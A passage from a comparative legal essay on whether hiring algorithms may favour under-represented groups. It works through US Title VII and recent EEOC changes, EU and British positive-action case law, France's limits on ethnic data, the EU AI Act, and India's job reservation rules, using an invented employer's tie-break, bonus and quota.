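Suppose the employer in the invented example draws lots among the tied applicants, and B applicants complain of disparate impact. Under the traditional reading, the employer would have to show that its scores measure something the job requires. Under the new reading, a court would presume that they do, and the B applicants would also have to separate the effect of the software from the effect of worse schools, then find another selection method that works as well and costs no more. Few rejected applicants could do that without seeing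 how the program works.

The opinion has weaker legal support than its tone suggests. Much of it comes from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court decision about voting districts, and from a concurrence in *Ricci* by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Its strict view of alternatives comes partly from *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, which the Court decided on 5 June 1989. But the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on 4 June 1989. *Wards Cove* was quoting a 1988 opinion on this point, but only four justices had joined that opinion. The concern about incentives has stronger support, because a majority of the Court expressed it in a 2015 housing case, though the same majority upheld disparate-impact claims in housing.

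Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's note for employers, stresses that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in the statute. Private plaintiffs and people with claims under state law can still sue, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stopped checking its software because of the opinion could still lose in court.

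In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) argues for the older approach, disparate-impact law. She writes that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Disparate-impact law is useful in such cases because the applicant need not prove intent. The test is whether the screen measures what the job requires, and it applies to AI as well as to diploma requirements.

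### What the employment commission withdrew

On 29 June 2026 the EEOC voted to withdraw its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. In them, it had advised employers to examine their own practices and, if they found a reasonable basis for action, to consider race-conscious measures such as "goals and timetables". An employer did not first have to establish that it had broken the law. The EEOC (2026) said that the guidelines conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court decisions, and quoted the holding in *Ames* that every individual has the same protections.

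The withdrawal of the guidelines removed a legal defence for employers. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, a company that had followed the guidelines in good faith, with a written and dated plan, could cite them if someone challenged the plan. Companies can't use this defence for actions taken after the withdrawal, but earlier actions remain protected. The practical loss may be small, since the EEOC said it had found no court decision in which the guidelines had protected an employer.

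DirectEmployers reports that the EEOC declined to say whether *Weber* and *Johnson* are still good law and deferred to the Justice Department. The department's Office of Legal Counsel had written only that "some might argue" that later decisions had fatally undercut them. Neither agency can overrule the Supreme Court, so lower courts must keep applying both precedents until the justices say otherwise.

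WisBusiness' *Employers likely to face ‘increased scrutiny’ of affirmative action programs* (July 2026) summarizes advice from the law firm Michael Best. The firm considers a voluntary plan defensible in limited circumstances. The plan should remedy past discrimination, rest on a documented imbalance or barrier, and avoid quotas and undue harm to others. The firm expects the withdrawal to make employers less willing to risk adopting such a plan.

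The EEOC is also moving to withdraw its guidance on disparate impact. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, explain how to prove that a test is job-related and are the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed withdrawal had gone to the White House for review. The commission's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review described this timetable and noted that the commission had not yet issued a final rule. The withdrawal would not change how the other agencies interpret the guidelines.

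On 28 October the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, but said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted because of it. The guidance was relevant to software that screens out applicants with a record.

Since 1966, large companies have had to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category each year. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish these reports and five related ones, and on 8 December it voted 2–1 to end the requirement for large companies. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports the arguments on both sides. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, said that companies had used the figures to set diversity targets and then made hiring decisions based on race and sex. The commission can still subpoena figures for an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat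 on the commission, replied that erasing data would make discrimination harder to prove. Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the EEOC, said that the reports had helped staff quickly identify which employers to look at.

Both sides have a point, because the same figures can be used to reveal discrimination and to guide a preference. But a subpoena requires an existing investigation, and investigators used the reports, among other things, to decide where to start.

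### The tie-break, the bonus and the quota

Suppose now that the invented employer is a private company, that group A is White and that group B is Black.

The tie-break never puts anyone ahead of a person with a higher score, but race still decides the outcome, and Title VII has no exception for ties. A federal appeals court ruled on such a tie in *Taxman v. Piscataway* (1996). A New Jersey school board had to dismiss one of two teachers with equal seniority, and it kept the Black teacher for diversity. The court ruled for the White teacher because the board was not remedying past discrimination and because losing a job is a heavy burden. The parties settled before the Supreme Court decided the case. In 2026 the same appeals court again held, in *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield*, that a diversity preference is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision.

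The hypothetical employer would have a stronger case than the school board if its tie-break were part of a temporary plan to open up jobs from which Black workers had long been excluded. It could then rely on *Weber* and *Johnson*, and missing an interview is a much lighter loss than dismissal. This is the easiest of the three measures to defend, but that gives the employer little assurance while the enforcement agencies regard any use of race as suspect.

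Widening the tie-break to cover near-ties raises another problem. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), another appeals court allowed a city to treat test scores within a range as equal, since small differences are often meaningless. But the court warned that doing this to make Black candidates' scores look higher would be race norming. The invented employer's four-point band closely fits that warning if the employer chose the width to move B applicants up.

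The 5-point bonus is the hardest to defend, because it does what Congress banned in 1991, and the ban has no exception for remedial purposes. The employer's best argument would be that a program's rating of résumés is not an "employment related test", a term the Act does not define. Even if a court agreed, the employer would still have to justify the preference under *Weber*.

The invented employer's quota of half looks almost like Kaiser's plan, which also reserved half the places for a group that made up about 40 percent of the relevant population. But Kaiser picked its trainees by seniority, while the invented employer ranks people by score. Its quota would let in B applicants at scores that keep A applicants out, which is hard to tell apart from using two cut-offs. An employer that reserved places as Kaiser did could cite a Supreme Court precedent for doing so, but could still break the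 1991 ban if it filled them by score.

Under US law, then, how an employer makes a hiring list matters as well as who is on it. A better test, on which B applicants happened to score higher, might select the same 20 people as the 5-point bonus without using a preference.

### Whether a program's designer may think about race

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang's *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) looks for a legal basis on which a program could take race into account. It accepts that courts would probably treat many techniques for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. The university admissions cases offered little support for such programs even before 2023. The Supreme Court had told universities to consider each applicant as an individual, and in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003) it had rejected a system that gave minority applicants a fixed number of points. A program fails that test because it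 needs exact weights.

Ho and Xiang turned to cases about government contracts. In *Richmond v. Croson* (1989), the Court struck down a city's rule that 30 percent of the value of its building contracts must go to minority-owned subcontractors, because the city had cited only discrimination in general. But a government could act if it had strong evidence that it had taken part in specific discrimination. One example is a large gap between minority-owned firms' share of qualified firms and their share of contracts. Numbers help justify a preference in these cases because the government must measure the harm and fit the remedy to it. Ho and Xiang argued that a computer program could likewise correct for the part of the present disparity that the organisation's own past discrimination had caused, and no more.

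Suppose the invented employer could prove that its own recruiters had underrated Black employees, and that software trained on their ratings therefore scored B applicants 3 points too low. Ho and Xiang's argument would support a correction of 3 points but not of 5. If bad schools accounted for the other 2 points, the employer could not correct for them on this basis. A 3-point correction selects the same 20 people as the tie-break, because B applicants with 80 points move ahead of A applicants with 81, while B applicants with 77 still miss out. Ho and Xiang acknowledged that their approach was limited and called for more research on how to separate the causes of a disparity.

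Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argued instead that many of these techniques need no special justification, because they do not discriminate against anyone. No hiring model is uniquely correct, and applicants have no right to the version that suits them best. Suppose a designer compares results by race and finds that the program marks down people from certain colleges, although the college does not predict how well they will work. If the designer removes that feature, the same program assesses everyone, without data on their race. *Ricci* supports this view, because the Court allowed employers to consider race when designing a test and objected to New Haven's decision to discard results that candidates had already earned.

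The Office of Legal Counsel rejects that distinction for rules meant to change the racial balance, which it considers intentional discrimination even if the rules themselves are neutral. Lucas told NPR that using demographic data becomes unlawful if it motivates a decision "in whole or in part". For its claim about neutral rules, however, the office relies partly on Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal in 2024 to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy. The refusal left in place a lower court's decision that the policy was lawful.

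Kim's argument is strongest for the designer who removes the colleges, because that feature predicted nothing and there was a reason to remove it regardless of who benefited. The argument is weaker for a designer who tries hundreds of models and keeps whichever one gives both groups equal selection rates, particularly if that model is less accurate than the others. Timing also matters, since a company that reworks its program after seeing how this month's applicants ranked is in much the same position as New Haven.

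The objection would also force employers to break one part of Title VII to obey another. The 1991 Act lets applicants win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused, and an employer can't look for one without comparing how groups fare. The objection would treat that comparison as evidence of discrimination. The office recognizes this conflict and resolves it by narrowing disparate-impact law, while Kim's reading would let employers consider how groups fare when they design their hiring methods.

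Ho and Xiang's legal route has narrowed further since 2023. The *Harvard* majority recognised remedies for past discrimination only for "specific, identified instances" that broke the Constitution or a statute. A federal judge in Tennessee then ruled in 2023 against a government contracting programme that presumed members of certain racial groups to be disadvantaged, and a federal judge in Texas ruled in 2024 against a programme that used the same kind of presumption to help minority-owned businesses. Software normally uses categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic", which the Office of Legal Counsel considers too broad. The Office also says that racial preferences need an end date.

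A private employer faces further difficulties with this route. The contracting cases interpret the Constitution, so they neither settle what Title VII allows nor lift the 1991 ban on adjusting scores. The employer would also have to document its own discrimination, and rejected applicants could use that evidence to sue. The argument is better suited to a public agency that a court has already found to have discriminated than to a company that has bought hiring software and wants to be fair.

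### Colorado's exemption for increasing diversity

Colorado's 2024 law on artificial intelligence set out to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" by programs that make important decisions about them, including hiring decisions. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) excluded two uses from the definition. Companies could test their own systems to find, reduce or prevent discrimination, and they could use a system solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

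The second exclusion covers using algorithms for outreach, to enlarge the pool of applicants, but does not mention using them to choose among applicants. The invented employer could use a program to find a forty-first applicant from group B, but would get no obvious protection for giving that applicant 5 extra points. Colorado could not have authorised the points either, because a state law cannot permit what Title VII forbids.

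Elon Musk's company xAI sued in 2026 to block the Colorado law before it was due to take effect on 30 June. HR Dive reports that the company argued the law violated free speech, due process and equal protection, and exceeded the limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. The equal-protection claim targeted the diversity clause. xAI argued that Colorado was forbidding unequal treatment in general while promoting the kind it liked. The clause covers only outreach, which weakens the claim but does not defeat it, because showing a job advertisement only to members of one group also treats people unequally.

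The federal court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state, without ruling on any of this. Under the order, xAI would have 28 days to seek an injunction or amend its complaint once Colorado adopted either rules to implement the law or legislation to amend or replace it. Legislators were already drafting a successor, according to Government Technology's *Lawsuit Targets Colorado’s AI Law as Its Successor Is Drafted*. During the suspension, employers still had an exemption from the Colorado law, which the state was not enforcing, and Title VII remained in full force.

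## Hiring law in the European Union and Britain

Unlike Title VII, European Union law has a written exception for positive action. The EU's treaty allows it for the under-represented sex, and EU directives give similar permission for racial or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. When filling a job, an employer may favour the under-represented group only among candidates of equal merit, and only if an individual's circumstances can still reverse the result. Britain left the EU in 2020 but has a similar rule in its own statute.

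### A permission without a duty

EU law bans discrimination by employers in every member state, but it only permits positive action, through an exception in the directives. In *Gender-based positive action in employment in Europe* (2019), a report for the European Commission, McCrudden explains that the EU has urged positive action for women since the 1980s but left the decision to national governments. Most of them have left it to employers.

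As Weerts and colleagues note, the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law, held in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986) that the ban on indirect discrimination did not require an employer to design its pension scheme around the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying. Employers must, however, make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers.

McCrudden found that few employers use the permission. Their measures are sporadic and hardly anyone monitors the results. Legal uncertainty also deters employers and governments from trying more. Some states do require public employers, or all employers, to take positive action. Every state must respect the limits the Court set in four cases between 1995 and 2000.

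### From Kalanke to Abrahamsson

Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann worked for Bremen's parks department, and both were shortlisted for section manager. According to *Case Law* (Brems 1995), the managers wanted Kalanke, but the staff committee objected and Glissmann received priority. Bremen's law gave automatic priority to an equally qualified woman in any pay bracket where women made up less than half of the staff.

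Bremen's rule favoured women only as a tie-break, but the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected it in *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995). The judges objected to giving women "absolute and unconditional priority". EU law allowed measures that helped women compete on an equal footing, but Bremen's rule aimed directly at equal representation.

Hellmut Marschall, a teacher, challenged a similar rule in North Rhine-Westphalia. That rule had an extra clause that allowed reasons specific to an individual man to outweigh the woman's priority. The Court accepted the rule in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), on two conditions. The employer must guarantee every equally qualified man an objective assessment of all the criteria specific to the candidates, and those criteria must not discriminate against women.

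The judges reasoned that equal qualifications do not give men and women equal chances, because employers tend to promote the man out of prejudice about women's careers. If employers already break ties in men's favour, a tie-break for women offsets that advantage. The same argument would have supported Bremen's rule. The rulings differed because of the extra clause, which lawyers call a saving clause.

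In *Badeck* (2000), the Court approved measures for the public service in the German state of Hesse. The state set targets for women's share of posts and used a tie-break in their favour, though certain other candidates, such as seriously disabled people and the long-term unemployed, could still take priority. In universities, women's share of temporary academic posts had to at least match their share of graduates or students in the subject. Women also received at least half the training places in occupations where they were under-represented, provided that training was also available outside the public service.

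Where women were under-represented, Hesse also required employers to invite at least as many women as men to interview, or every woman who applied, provided the women met the requirements for the post. The Court allowed this because an interview offers only an opportunity and does not decide who gets the job.

The limit on merit came a few months later, in a dispute over a professorship of hydrospheric sciences at the University of Gothenburg. Eight people applied, according to a summary of *Katarina Abrahamsson and Leif Anderson v Elisabet Fogelqvist*. The university appointed Fogelqvist, although the selection board had rated Anderson higher on scientific merit. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the Swedish rule gave precedence to a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex unless the gap in merit was so large that the appointment would no longer be objective.

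The Court held that this went too far, even though Sweden had applied the rule to only a small number of posts. The judges also found the Swedish method disproportionate under the treaty's own clause on positive action, in force since 1999. They did allow a preference between candidates of "equivalent or substantially equivalent" merit, again with an individual assessment. The candidates therefore need not be exactly tied, but the Court did not specify how close they must be.

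Employers can also define merit themselves under the test. Weerts and colleagues point out that Fogelqvist's greater administrative experience did not count as decisive, and that women often take on tasks that selection boards undervalue. A university could give such work more weight for all candidates, which might change the ranking without giving preference to women.

### Company boards and ethnic minorities

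In 2022 the EU required a preference of this kind for company boards. Directive 2022/2381 gave large listed companies until 30 June 2026 to fill at least 40 percent of non-executive directorships, or 33 percent of all directorships, with members of the under-represented sex. A company that falls short must compare candidates on criteria set in advance. If two are equally qualified, it must prefer the one of the under-represented sex unless, in exceptional cases, an individual assessment favours the other.

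The directive combines a numerical target with the tie-break from *Marschall*. A company that misses the target has to explain why and what it will do about it, and the penalties are for breaking the rules on selection and reporting. A rejected candidate can ask for the selection criteria and the comparison of candidates, and a company that faces a plausible complaint must prove that it followed the rules. The directive doesn't cover ordinary jobs.

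The Race Equality Directive of 2000 permits "specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages" linked to racial or ethnic origin, but the Court's hiring cases have been about sex. An employer could argue that the directive allows more freedom than those cases do, since its wording does not mention under-representation. Two pieces of evidence suggest that the Court would apply much the same test to race as to sex.

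In *Cresco* (2019), the Court of Justice considered an Austrian law that gave a paid holiday on Good Friday only to members of four churches. The exception for religion has almost the same wording as the one for ethnicity, and the judges interpreted it by analogy with their cases on sex discrimination. They required the measure to be proportionate and found that it was not. The other evidence is the express exemption that EU legislators wrote into the employment directive of 2000 for the Catholic quota in Northern Ireland's police, described earlier. They would hardly have needed it if the general permission covered quotas, though legislators sometimes add an exemption just to remove doubt.

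An employer also has to show that the group is under-represented. Most employers know how many women they employ, but many in Europe have no figures on their employees' ethnicity.

### France: quotas for women and limits on ethnic data

France has gone further than EU law requires for women and has made similar measures for ethnic minorities almost impossible. Its Constitutional Council struck down sex quotas for local elections in 1982 and for company boards in 2006. Parliament amended the constitution in 2008 so that statutes could promote women's equal access to positions of professional responsibility. A 2011 law required large companies to have at least 40 percent of each sex on their boards, and appointments that break this rule are void. Under a 2021 law, women and men must each hold at least 30 percent of senior management posts in companies with at least 1,000 employees from March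 2026, and 40 percent from March 2029.

France's constitution guarantees equality before the law "without distinction of origin, race or religion", and the amendment of 2008 left that guarantee unchanged. A data protection law of 1978 forbids collecting information on people's racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. In 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a proposal to make it easier to collect this information for research. The council held that studies of diversity could use objective facts such as a person's name or earlier nationality, but could not be based on ethnic origin or race.

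French researchers often use the birthplace of a person's parents instead, which misses discrimination against people whose families have been in France for generations. Governments have targeted help by area. Between 2018 and 2024, for example, the state subsidised employers who hired unemployed people from designated poor neighbourhoods. Such a programme can reach many people from ethnic minorities without recording anyone's ethnicity, but it also helps their White neighbours and does not help minority applicants who live elsewhere.

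A French employer could therefore give hiring software each applicant's sex but ordinarily not their ethnicity. The software could still disadvantage minorities through names, addresses or schools, and the employer would find this harder to detect without ethnicity data.

### Britain: a tie-break for any protected group

In England, Wales and Scotland, section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 allows an employer to prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group, and it covers race as well as sex. The candidate must be "as qualified as" the other candidate, and the preference must be a proportionate way of reducing the disadvantage or increasing the group's participation. An employer may not have a policy of routinely favouring the group. This restriction has much the same effect as the ban on automatic priority in *Kalanke*. Section 158 covers outreach, training and other support,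 and does not require candidates to be equally qualified.

Matthew Furlong, a White heterosexual man, applied to become a police constable in Cheshire in 2017. The force treated all 127 candidates who passed the interview as equally qualified, then gave priority to those from under-represented groups. An employment tribunal ruled in 2019 that the force had discriminated against Furlong because of his race, sex and sexual orientation. The tribunal did not accept that all 127 were of equal merit. The force had set a low pass mark and ignored differences above it, so its "tie-break" could put a weaker candidate ahead of a much stronger one.

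The Royal Air Force (RAF) broke the law at a later stage. In 2020 and 2021, its recruiters were under pressure to meet diversity targets that were ambitious but lawful, and they moved women and ethnic minority recruits ahead of White men in the queue for initial training. Everyone in the queue had already qualified, but the recruiters had not compared individuals before deciding who should wait. The head of recruitment, Group Captain Elizabeth Nicholl, objected that this was unlawful and resigned. An inquiry found in 2023 that the RAF had discriminated, and the RAF apologised and compensated 31 men whose training it had delayed.

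### The invented employer in Europe

Suppose that in the invented example group A is men and group B is women, women are under-represented in the job, and all 100 applicants meet its basic requirements. The result depends partly on whether the program selects people to interview or people to hire. The employer would also need permission in national law, because the directives allow states to authorise positive action and some states do not extend it to private companies. The table shows the probable results if the employer has that permission.

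| Rule (invented example) | EU: choosing whom to hire | EU: choosing whom to interview | Britain: either stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic tie-break | Unlawful (*Kalanke*) | Probably lawful (*Badeck*) | Unlawful as a routine policy |
| Tie-break with individual assessment | Lawful if proportionate (*Marschall*) | Lawful if proportionate | Lawful if proportionate |
| Bonus of 5 points | Unlawful (*Abrahamsson*) | Doubtful | Unlawful |
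| Quota of half | Unlawful | Arguable (*Badeck*) | Unlawful |

When the program chooses whom to hire, the bonus fails the legal test both because it works automatically, like Bremen's rule, and because it puts women with 77 points ahead of men with 81. To argue that 77 and 81 are "substantially equivalent", the employer would need evidence that the scores are too imprecise to distinguish between the candidates. It would repeat Cheshire's mistake if it chose a four-point band because that produced the number of women it wanted.

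When the program chooses only whom to interview, the quota of half has stronger legal support than the bonus because it resembles Hesse's interview rule. But Hesse's employers could comply by inviting extra women, whereas this employer has only 20 places and would turn away men with at least 82 points. A court could regard that loss as disproportionate. British employers have less freedom because section 159 covers any preference "in connection with recruitment", so it requires equal qualifications at the interview stage too.

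A program can fail the legal test even if it prefers women only to break genuine ties. If it gives women the last four places and shows recruiters only the final 20 names, nobody considers whether a rejected man's circumstances should have outweighed the preference. Programming in a list of exceptions, like the one Hesse's authorities wrote, would not be enough, because *Marschall* requires an assessment of all the criteria specific to the candidates, and no designer can list all of those in advance.

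Human review helps only if it includes the people the program left out. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, describe a system at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company with more than 160,000 CVs in its database. The program compares each CV with the job advertisement and suggests the best matches. Recruiters then search the database themselves and decide whom to contact, so a person the program overlooked still has a chance. An employer adding a tie-break to such a system could require recruiters to look at every tied candidate before settling on a list.

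EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they significantly affect a person. In *Schufa* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice applied those restrictions to a score on which the human decision-maker relied heavily. The restrictions might therefore still apply to a hiring system if a recruiter simply approves its top 20 candidates.

### Whether EU law is more open to affirmative algorithms

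Lima and colleagues suggest that EU law may be more open to affirmative algorithms because it pays more attention to historical disadvantage. They are right about tie-breaks. A European employer can cite a written legal permission and *Marschall*, while an American employer has to rely on old precedents that the enforcement agencies no longer support.

US and European law differ less on stronger measures than their comment suggests. The 5-point bonus would probably be unlawful in both the US and Europe if it decided who got the job. The US Supreme Court allowed Kaiser to reserve half its training places for Black workers, and the Court of Justice allowed Hesse to reserve half of certain training places for women. European judges might also have upheld the promotion in *Johnson*, where a woman with 73 points was chosen over a man with 75, if they had treated the two scores as substantially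 equivalent.

The program that participants read about might not pass the European test even if it was only a tie-break. The description mentioned no individual assessment and no evidence of under-representation. It said that the program "was found to" favour a group, which gives a court no stated aim to test for proportionality. The EU's permission also does not extend to the bail program, because neither the employment directives nor the Race Equality Directive covers criminal courts.

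Philipp Hacker's *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early study of fairness techniques under EU equality law. Weerts and colleagues cite it among works that compare group fairness measures, such as equal selection rates, with quotas. If these measures count as positive action, they must pass the Court's strict test, and most fail it when the groups' scores differ.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, suggests that courts applying the ban on indirect discrimination compare a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones. Under the lottery in the invented example, women are 45 percent of those rejected and 20 percent of those invited. With the bonus, they are 40 percent of each. The bonus therefore removes the statistical sign of discrimination, but it is also the rule most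 likely to break the limits on positive action.

Their method also lets a court limit the comparison to people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Among applicants with the same score, the lottery gives men and women the same chance, so the disparity disappears. The remaining question is whether the score is a legitimate basis for comparison or itself reflects discrimination. In a companion article, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), the three argue that many popular fairness measures take existing inequalities for granted. In their view, an employer that uses such a measure should have to justify it, because EU law aims at substantive equality.

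Weerts and colleagues argue that correcting biased training data is not positive action, and they extend this argument to programs that are less accurate for one group than another. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a case of this kind in 2023, when the dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute concluded that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act. The case is helpful to designers, but the institute's opinions are not binding, and a dating app, unlike an employer, has no fixed number of jobs to fill.

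How an employer corrects for bias also matters legally. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled against insurers' use of sex to set premiums, even as a statistical guide to risk. Adding 3 points to every woman's score because recruiters underrated women on average is open to a similar objection, since recruiters will not have underrated all of them. Weerts and colleagues prefer to change what the program predicts. For example, an employer could replace past recruiters' choices with a better measure of job performance. This is legally safer and probably more accurate, but the employer has to find a measure that is not itself biased.

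They also propose a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users of a program would have to justify what it predicts and how they turn its scores into decisions, and show that they had dealt with differences in accuracy between groups. Employers would have less reason to fear that checking for bias exposes them to claims of preferential treatment, but the duty would not settle how large a correction they may make.

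### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software for recruiting and selecting people as "high-risk", including programs that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Suppliers must manage the software's risks, examine their data for bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. Employers must tell applicants when they use such software and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act does not prescribe a measure of fairness or authorise preference for any group, so equality law still determines whether a tie-break or bonus is lawful.

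Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a new date of 2 December 2027 for hiring software and most other high-risk uses. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

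The same regulation changed the rules on sensitive data from 27 July 2026. EU law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not to data on sex. The original Act let suppliers of high-risk systems use protected data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to employers who use the systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI. They may use such data only when "strictly necessary" and when other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

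The EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that the permission remain clearly limited and apply only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. Article 4a allows employers to look for bias but does not require it. From December 2027, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias.

Article 4a suits a company that uses ethnic data to discover that its program undervalues certain schools, changes the program and then deletes the data. It is a poor basis for an ethnic tie-break, because the employer would need to know every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the preference lasted. That employer would need another legal ground, such as the applicants' explicit consent. In France, Article 4a is also hard to reconcile with the Constitutional Council's 2007 ruling. Although an EU regulation applies directly in every member state,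 a French company that recorded its applicants' ethnicity to test its software would take a considerable legal risk.

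## India: reserved public jobs and group rules in bail

In India, a public employer can appoint someone with a lower score because of the group that person belongs to, which the Court of Justice ruled out in *Abrahamsson*. Under this system, called reservation, the central government sets aside about 60 percent of the posts it fills by national competition. Some Indian bail rules also depend on group membership. They favour women, children and the sick, and make it harder for people accused of caste violence to avoid arrest.

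### Who can claim a reserved post

Article 16 of the constitution guarantees equal opportunity in public employment and forbids discrimination by caste, religion, sex and several other traits. Its fourth clause allows the state to reserve posts for "any backward class of citizens" that it considers inadequately represented in its services. Like the EU's exception, the clause permits preference without requiring it, but Indian governments have used it on a larger scale than European governments have used theirs.

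Castes are hereditary groups that Hindu tradition ranked and tied to occupations, and their members mostly marry among themselves. The Scheduled Castes are the castes that others treated as untouchable, and many of their members call themselves Dalits. The Scheduled Tribes are indigenous communities. The Other Backward Classes (OBCs) are a larger and more varied category that includes some Muslim and Christian communities. In 2019 Parliament added a fourth group, the "economically weaker sections", made up of poorer people who belong to none of the other three.

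The Department of Personnel & Training's *Provisions relating to SCs, STs and OBCs* sets out the first three shares. The department's *Reservation for Economically Weaker Sections* (2019) adds the fourth and includes a model roster for allotting posts.

| Group | Share of posts | Posts among the first 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled Castes | 15% | 3 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 7.5% | 1 |
| Other Backward Classes | 27% | 5 |
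| Economically weaker sections | 10% | 1 |
| Open to everyone | 40.5% | 10 |

The roster numbers posts in order and multiplies each post's number by each group's share. A group normally gets a post each time its product reaches a new whole number. The Other Backward Classes, with a 27 percent share, get the fourth post (4 × 0.27 = 1.08). The Scheduled Castes, with 15 percent, get the seventh (7 × 0.15 = 1.05), and the economically weaker sections, with 10 percent, get the tenth (10 × 0.10 = 1).

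### Filling the post

Candidates for reserved posts need the same educational qualifications as everyone else. Members of the Scheduled Castes and Tribes pay no examination fee and may be up to five years over the usual age limit, while OBC candidates may be up to three years over. If too few of these candidates meet the general standard, the employer fills the remaining reserved posts with those who meet a lower one, as long as they are fit for the job.

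Anyone from these groups who wins an open post on merit does not count towards the quota, so the reserved share is a minimum for the group. In *Rajasthan High Court v. Rajat Yadav* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to shortlisting. Some reserved categories had higher cut-offs than the general list, so candidates from those categories who beat the general cut-off had still not reached the next stage.

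A public employer that finds no suitable candidate for a reserved post cannot simply give it to someone outside the group. The Department of Financial Services (2026) described the procedure for posts filled by new recruits in a June order. The ministry must first ask the national commission for the group to comment, put a proposal to a committee of senior officials and get the approval of the minister in charge of personnel. Unfilled posts reserved for the economically weaker sections lapse after a year, but other unfilled reserved posts become a backlog.

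The Department of Personnel & Training illustrates this with a service of 1,000 posts. When 200 of them fall vacant, the service is short of 40 Scheduled Caste, 10 Scheduled Tribe and 170 OBC employees. It may reserve only half of that year's vacancies, so it allots 100 posts to the three groups (32, 10 and 58) and leaves the rest of the shortfall for later. Any reserved posts it cannot fill carry over to the next year and do not count towards that year's 50% limit.

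Quotas for disabled people, and in several states for women, overlap with the caste quotas, so a disabled Dalit can fill a disabled person's place and a Scheduled Caste place at once. *Affirmative Action in India via Vertical and Horizontal Reservations* (2022), by Tayfun Sönmez and Bumin Yenmez, examines a procedure that the Supreme Court laid down in 1995 for combining the two kinds of quota. Under that procedure, an OBC woman could be rejected while an open post reserved for women went to a lower-scoring woman from no disadvantaged caste. The Court ruled out that result in *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2020).

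### The 50 percent ceiling and the "creamy layer"

The OBC share dates from 1990, when the government announced it amid violent protests. A majority of nine Supreme Court judges upheld it two years later. In the lead judgment of *Indra Sawhney vs Union Of India* (1992), Justice Reddy wrote that officials could start from caste when looking for disadvantaged groups, but had to establish that a caste was socially backward and inadequately represented, not just poor.

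Drawing on American cases, the challengers argued that only groups suffering the lingering effects of past discrimination should qualify. Reddy replied that caste discrimination had not ended, so there was no need to look for lingering effects. An Indian ministry therefore does not have to prove its own past wrongdoing, as an American city must before it can prefer minority contractors.

The judges did limit reservation to 50 percent of posts, except in extraordinary situations such as remote communities outside the mainstream of national life. The 27 percent for OBCs brought the total at the time to 49.5 percent. Reddy reasoned that the constitution refers to adequate representation, which need not be proportionate, and that B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired its drafting committee, had expected reservation to cover a minority of posts.

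The constitution contained no such number at the time, and the Court had first suggested it in 1963 as a general guide. The constitution has mentioned the ceiling since 2000, when an amendment exempted backlog posts from it. In a 1976 case, Justice Fazal Ali thought that a state where 80 percent of people belonged to backward classes could reserve 80 percent of its jobs. His objection is strong if the purpose of reservation is to share power in proportion to population. The ceiling makes more sense as a protection for individual applicants, since the same article guarantees them equal opportunity.

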